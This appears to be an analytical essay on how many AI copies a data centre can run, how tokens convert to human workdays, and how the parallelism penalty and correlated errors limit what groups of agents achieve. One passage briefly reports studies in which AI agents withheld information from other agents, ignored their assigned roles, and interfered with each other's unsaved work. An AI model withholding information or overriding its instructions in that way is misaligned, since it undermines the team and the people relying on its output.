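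Theories take longer to judge than single results. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that theorems and proofs were always the residue of mathematical work, and that its real product is human understanding. This claim is too strong, because some people, such as engineers, need to know whether a statement they rely on is true. But Bloom's experience with problem 1 supports part of the argument. Astra built its counterexample from a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand why it worked, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

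Mathematicians can show that an AI's ideas matter by using them. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture had already inspired further work by August, three months after its release. Counting follow-up papers by people with no ties to OpenAI would test theory-building better than counting solved problems, but it would take years.

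## Counting copies of an AI as workers

A company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, so if one copy could do a researcher's job, the company would have the equivalent of a very large research staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this idea in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". According to passages quoted in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, the computers that trained such a model could run millions of copies of it, each about 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies could work on separate tasks or together "in the same way humans would collaborate".

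In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei compared AI to a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Fortune (2026) reports that he thought such AI might arrive within one to two years.

In this claim, the number of copies is much easier to check than how much human work one copy replaces or how well millions of them would collaborate.

### Why a training cluster can run so many copies

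Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Writing one token takes about two calculations for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training on one token takes about six per parameter, because the computer also has to work out how to change each parameter. A cluster of chips that trained a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days could write about 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or roughly 10 million a second. If each copy writes 10 tokens a second, the cluster could run about a million copies at once. The model's size doesn't affect this number, because a larger model needs proportionally more calculations for both training and writing.

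In practice the number would be lower, because chips generating text spend much of their time fetching data from memory. Epoch AI assumes they achieve only 5 to 30 per cent of their theoretical speed.

### Converting tokens into workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI's hardware could support. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models could write in a day by the number that would match one person's working day.

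Epoch first estimated OpenAI's daily token output from the company's chips. It put the total at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and assumed that about 480,000 of them were running models rather than training them. These could do about 10²⁵ calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch checked this against usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who use the model through their own software, that makes 20 trillion tokens. Epoch combined the two methods and got a median of 19 trillion.

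Epoch then converted a person's working day into tokens in two ways.

| How to measure a human workday | Tokens per workday | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5's use of tokens on METR's software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

The METR row is based on GPT-5 typically using between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Epoch combined both rows and estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

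Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. But OpenAI did not have 7 million spare workers, because the chips were already in use answering ChatGPT's users. Epoch also limits the claim to tasks that AI can do, and stresses that GPT-5 could not have done the jobs of 7 million people.

### The assumption that matters most

The number of tokens in a human workday changes the result more than anything else in Epoch's calculation.

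| Assumption | Epoch's range | Effect on the number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that match a human workday | 240,000 to 8 million | 33-fold |
| Tokens the chips can write in a day | 10 to 100 trillion | 10-fold |
| OpenAI's total stock of chips | 0.8 to 1.4 million H100s | Less than 2-fold |

Better data on chips would therefore improve the estimate very little. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025. That figure would raise the median from 7 million workers to about 11 million, a small change given the estimate's wide interval.

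The number of tokens equivalent to an hour of human work depends on the task, so no single conversion rate can be right. GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would amount to, but it may use a million tokens on debugging that would take a person an hour. Counting workers separately for each occupation would give more than one total.

An older method divides the available computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, OpenAI had enough computing power for about 100,000 workers. Epoch describes this as 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is 70 times larger. The brain method assumes, though nobody has shown, that each calculation produces as much thinking in a model as in a brain.

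Fewer copies of an AI fit on a chip when each one has to process a long text. Before a model writes each token, the chip reads stored data about all the earlier text, and a longer text takes up more memory. Epoch AI estimated that the world's newest Nvidia chips in late 2025 could write between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on the length of the text. An AI that follows a large software project for weeks is therefore much more expensive to run than one that answers short questions, and employees do much more long-running work of that kind than answering short questions.

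### Counting agents and hours

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, avoid the exchange rate by counting agents instead of tokens. They projected 2025–2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, and used this to calculate how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips manufacturers could build. They then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using leading models.

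Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so these agents would supply as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. If only a fifth of the computing power went to paying customers, as Li and Bye assume when they estimate revenue, the agents serving them would supply as many hours as 28 to 140 million employees.

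With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which takes less computing to run, the same chips could support 1.9 billion agents, enough to work as many hours as 8 billion people. The choice of model changes the count by a factor of between 11 and 58. Oddly, a less capable model that needs less computing produces a larger workforce. Li and Bye state that they count hours and that the quality of the work varies.

Estimates from hardware specifications can also be too high. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that when Epoch checked its new index of chip performance against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the calculated output.

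Any such count also needs a date. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a budget that pays for 1,000 agents of a given ability would pay for 13,000 a year later.

### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also presents the R&D Automation Index discussed earlier, includes a count of agents that were actually running. Mint reports that, by this count, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform.

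By Li and Bye's method, 30,000 agents work as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees. But the 30,000 may include agents that are waiting for a person. If they do, and the agents wait 80 per cent of the time, as those in Anthropic's other departments do, only about 6,000 were working at any moment. That is equivalent to about 25,000 full-time employees.

Even 25,000 extra employees would be hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the company had 3,000 researchers and engineers, adding 25,000 equally good colleagues would have multiplied its research staff by more than nine. Most of the additional hours evidently did not speed up progress.

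One reason could be that an agent is not yet as good as an employee. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (*Our latest work*). Research also needs computing power for experiments, which extra agents don't provide. Finally, even if every agent were a perfect employee, a project rarely goes nine times as fast with nine times as many workers.

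### The parallelism penalty

The parallelism penalty is the shortfall in output when work is spread over more workers at once. A common way to write it is

effective labour = *N*ᵏ,

where *N* is the number of workers and *k* is between 0 and 1. At *k* = 1 there is no penalty. At *k* = 0.8, doubling the workforce raises effective labour by 74 per cent, and at *k* = 0.5 by 41 per cent.

| Copies | Effective workers at *k* = 0.8 | Effective workers at *k* = 0.5 |
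|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 40 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 63,000 | 1,000 |

The penalty is especially large in research. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm are worth hardly more than one team. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

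When the digital workers share a single project, *k* matters even more than the exchange rate between tokens and work. Epoch's 7 million digital workers would count as about 300,000 workers at *k* = 0.8 but only 2,600 at *k* = 0.5, a difference of more than 100-fold. If they worked on 7 million unrelated tasks instead, such as answering customers' letters, all 7 million would count.

Running copies faster avoids the penalty that comes with adding more of them. A copy that thinks *s* times as fast does *s* times as much without extra coordination, so *N* such copies count as *s* × *N*ᵏ workers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed with 6 per cent of its computing power. They would do as much thinking as Amodei's 50 million geniuses would at human speed, but at *k* = 0.5 the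 million fast copies count as 50,000 workers and the 50 million slower ones as about 7,000. This advantage applies only to thinking, because a chemical reaction or a training run takes just as long however fast the researcher thinks.

### Where economists' estimates come from

The exponent comes from research on economic growth. Charles Jones used it in a 1995 model to represent what economists call "stepping on toes", when researchers duplicate each other's work. In a simple version of such models,

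growth rate of technology = *c* × *N*ᵏ ÷ *A*ᵝ,

where *c* is a constant, *N* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Historical data don't determine *k* separately from *β*. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year while technology grows at a steady 1 per cent. Growth stays steady only if *N*ᵏ and *A*ᵝ grow at the same rate, so 4*k* must equal *β*. A *k* of 0.8 with a *β* of 3.2 fits these data perfectly, and so does a *k* of 0.5 with a *β* of 2. Economists need other evidence or an assumption to choose between them.

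Even a good estimate of *k* for people might be wrong for AI. Two differences suggest a higher *k* for AI. A human field that doubles in size may have to hire less talented people, which lowers the measured *k*, while every copy of a model is equally able. Copies also don't need the years of training that new researchers need before they are useful. But identical copies lack the different backgrounds and hunches that new people bring to a field, which suggests a lower *k*.

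Extrapolation is another problem, because going from one worker to 10,000 takes more than 13 doublings, and human research effort has grown far less than that over the periods economists usually study. The formula also lets output rise without limit as *N* grows, which Trammell considers implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test one improvement before starting on the next.

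In Trammell's model, therefore, effective research effort equals the effort available, up to a ceiling set by how much current "parallelization technology" can put to use. Better simulators and tools for coordinating agents raise the ceiling. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual models stay valid. If it rises more slowly, progress takes longer to accelerate or may not keep accelerating. Trammell gives no value for the ceiling and says that researchers have barely studied it. The ceiling resembles the bottleneck formula for companies, except that here the limit can move.

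### Experiments with groups of agents

Experiments on small groups of agents confirm that the benefit depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked independently. In the other three, they had a coordinator, direct communication with each other, or both. The study covered 260 combinations of model, team and task from six benchmarks, and gave every set-up the same tools, prompts and computing power.

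Teams of agents did better than a single agent when the work was easy to divide, and worse when it was not. In the paper's first version, which covered 180 combinations, teams with a coordinator did about 80 per cent better on financial analysis, where one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. Each step in the plan changes what is possible in the next, so an agent that takes over halfway needs to know everything that happened before.

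All the set-ups had the same total computing power, so each message between agents left less for the task itself. The formula *N*ᵏ assumes that every additional copy brings its own chips, so these losses don't mean that *k* is negative. They are relevant to a company with a fixed budget, but a company that wants to know what a larger data centre would add needs results where computing power grows with the number of copies.

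*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that built web applications. Its title refers to a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who observed that adding people to a late project makes it later, partly because the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team. Eight workers form 28 pairs, and sixteen form 120. In the experiment, tokens used per agent fell until the team reached about eight agents, then rose. Sixteen agents therefore used more than twice as many tokens in total as eight. The optimum of eight is for token use only, and a customer in a hurry might still pay for a larger team if it finished sooner.

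*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined records of failed runs from seven systems and sorted the causes into 14 types. Some failures began with poor instructions, for example when an agent ignored its assigned role. In others, agents withheld information or disregarded what other agents told them. Teams also stopped too early or didn't check the result properly. Many of these problems resemble those in human groups, but they may be easier to fix in AI. When copies of Claude interfered with each other's unsaved work during the Bun port, Sumner changed their instructions and the port continued.

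Stronger models have since done well on a research problem. The Next Web describes an Anthropic demonstration from April 2026 in which nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended AI safety project and shared their findings in a forum. They closed 97 per cent of the performance gap the project targeted, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, and their computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working normal hours would work about 80 hours in a week, so the agents had roughly ten times as much working time.

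The demonstration shows that a group of agents can do better than two researchers at an affordable price. It is little help in estimating *k*, which would require results from one, three and 27 agents on the same problem. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends this kind of comparison, in which researchers measure what one more agent adds and compare it with that agent's cost.

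### Why AI groups could outdo human ones

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that people underestimate the collective advantages of AI because they think only about how clever a single model is. A human company can't duplicate its best engineer, but an AI company could copy a model along with everything it has learned on the job, including the local knowledge that people find hard to write down. It could also copy a whole team that works well together, so the new team wouldn't need the months that people take to get used to each other.

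Patel applies the same idea to management. A chief executive can follow only a tiny part of what happens in a large firm and relies on summaries that pass through several layers. Copies of an AI executive could read every report and negotiate with every supplier, then pass on what they learned to a central version. Such a firm would lose much less information between its lower levels and the top.

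Trammell agrees about copying and expects the switch from human to AI researchers to produce a large, one-time improvement in coordination. New copies can start with the same context as existing ones and share code and records of experiments without a training period. He adds that AI researchers will presumably not leave to start competing companies. Copies could therefore reduce both weak motivation and poor coordination, the two causes of what Steiner calls process loss.

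Some of this already works. The nine agents in Anthropic's demonstration shared findings through their forum. Passing on everything that thousands of copies have learned is harder. A written record can be copied exactly, but another agent still has to find the relevant part and read it. The more text each agent reads, the fewer agents fit on each chip. Patel's central executive would face an extreme form of this problem, because the copies would produce far more text than one model could take in.

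### Copies share blind spots

Identical copies also make identical mistakes. This matters little when they divide up a task, but a lot when they check each other's work. Suppose a program has 100 errors and a reviewer misses ten. A second, independent reviewer who also misses one in ten would leave only about one error unnoticed. But if the reviewers are copies of the same model, and that model cannot recognise eight of the ten missed errors, even a thousand copies would miss those eight.

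Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers, which suggests the problem may not go away as models improve.

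The 60 per cent figure covers only cases in which both models were wrong, so it is not the correlation *r* that determines a crowd's effective size. It still helps explain why adding more bots made Metaculus's bot teams worse and why discussion helped groups of different models but not groups of clones.

Research depends on variety as well as on checking. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it for decades. He considers the similarity of today's copies a severe but not permanent limitation. Neural networks are much easier to change than brains, so developers should eventually be able to build AI teams that are more varied than human ones. However, this variety could reduce the advantages of copying, because copies that learn different things and reason differently no longer start from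 the same context and may need more time to understand each other.

### Measurements that would decide between them

Trammell proposes giving ever larger populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed time. The results would be hard to interpret because improvements get harder to find as the work goes on. If a hundred agents achieved only twice as much as one, it could be because they duplicated each other's work or because the easy improvements had run out.

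One could separate these explanations by measuring time instead of progress. If 16 agents take one day to reach a result that takes a single agent four days, they count as four workers, and *k* is ln 4 ÷ ln 16, or 0.5. The group and the single agent have found improvements of the same total size, so the growing difficulty affects them equally. The single agent needs a good way to keep notes over the four days, or losing track of earlier work will slow it down and make the group look better than it is.

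Repeating the test with and without a shared record of experiments would show how much shared memory contributes. Patel's automated firm would look more realistic if *k* rose towards 1 with better tools. If *k* stayed near 0.5 despite them, a country of geniuses would achieve much less than one would expect from its population.

To measure blind spots, researchers could plant errors in code or proofs and compare three teams of reviewers with equal individual ability: one of copies, one of different models and one of people. The main measure would be the share of errors that every member of a team misses, and how slowly that share falls as the team grows. Human teams should also take the tests of *k*, working on the same problems with their hours recorded. Without them, an experiment could show that AI groups have a large parallelism penalty, but not whether human groups have a larger one.
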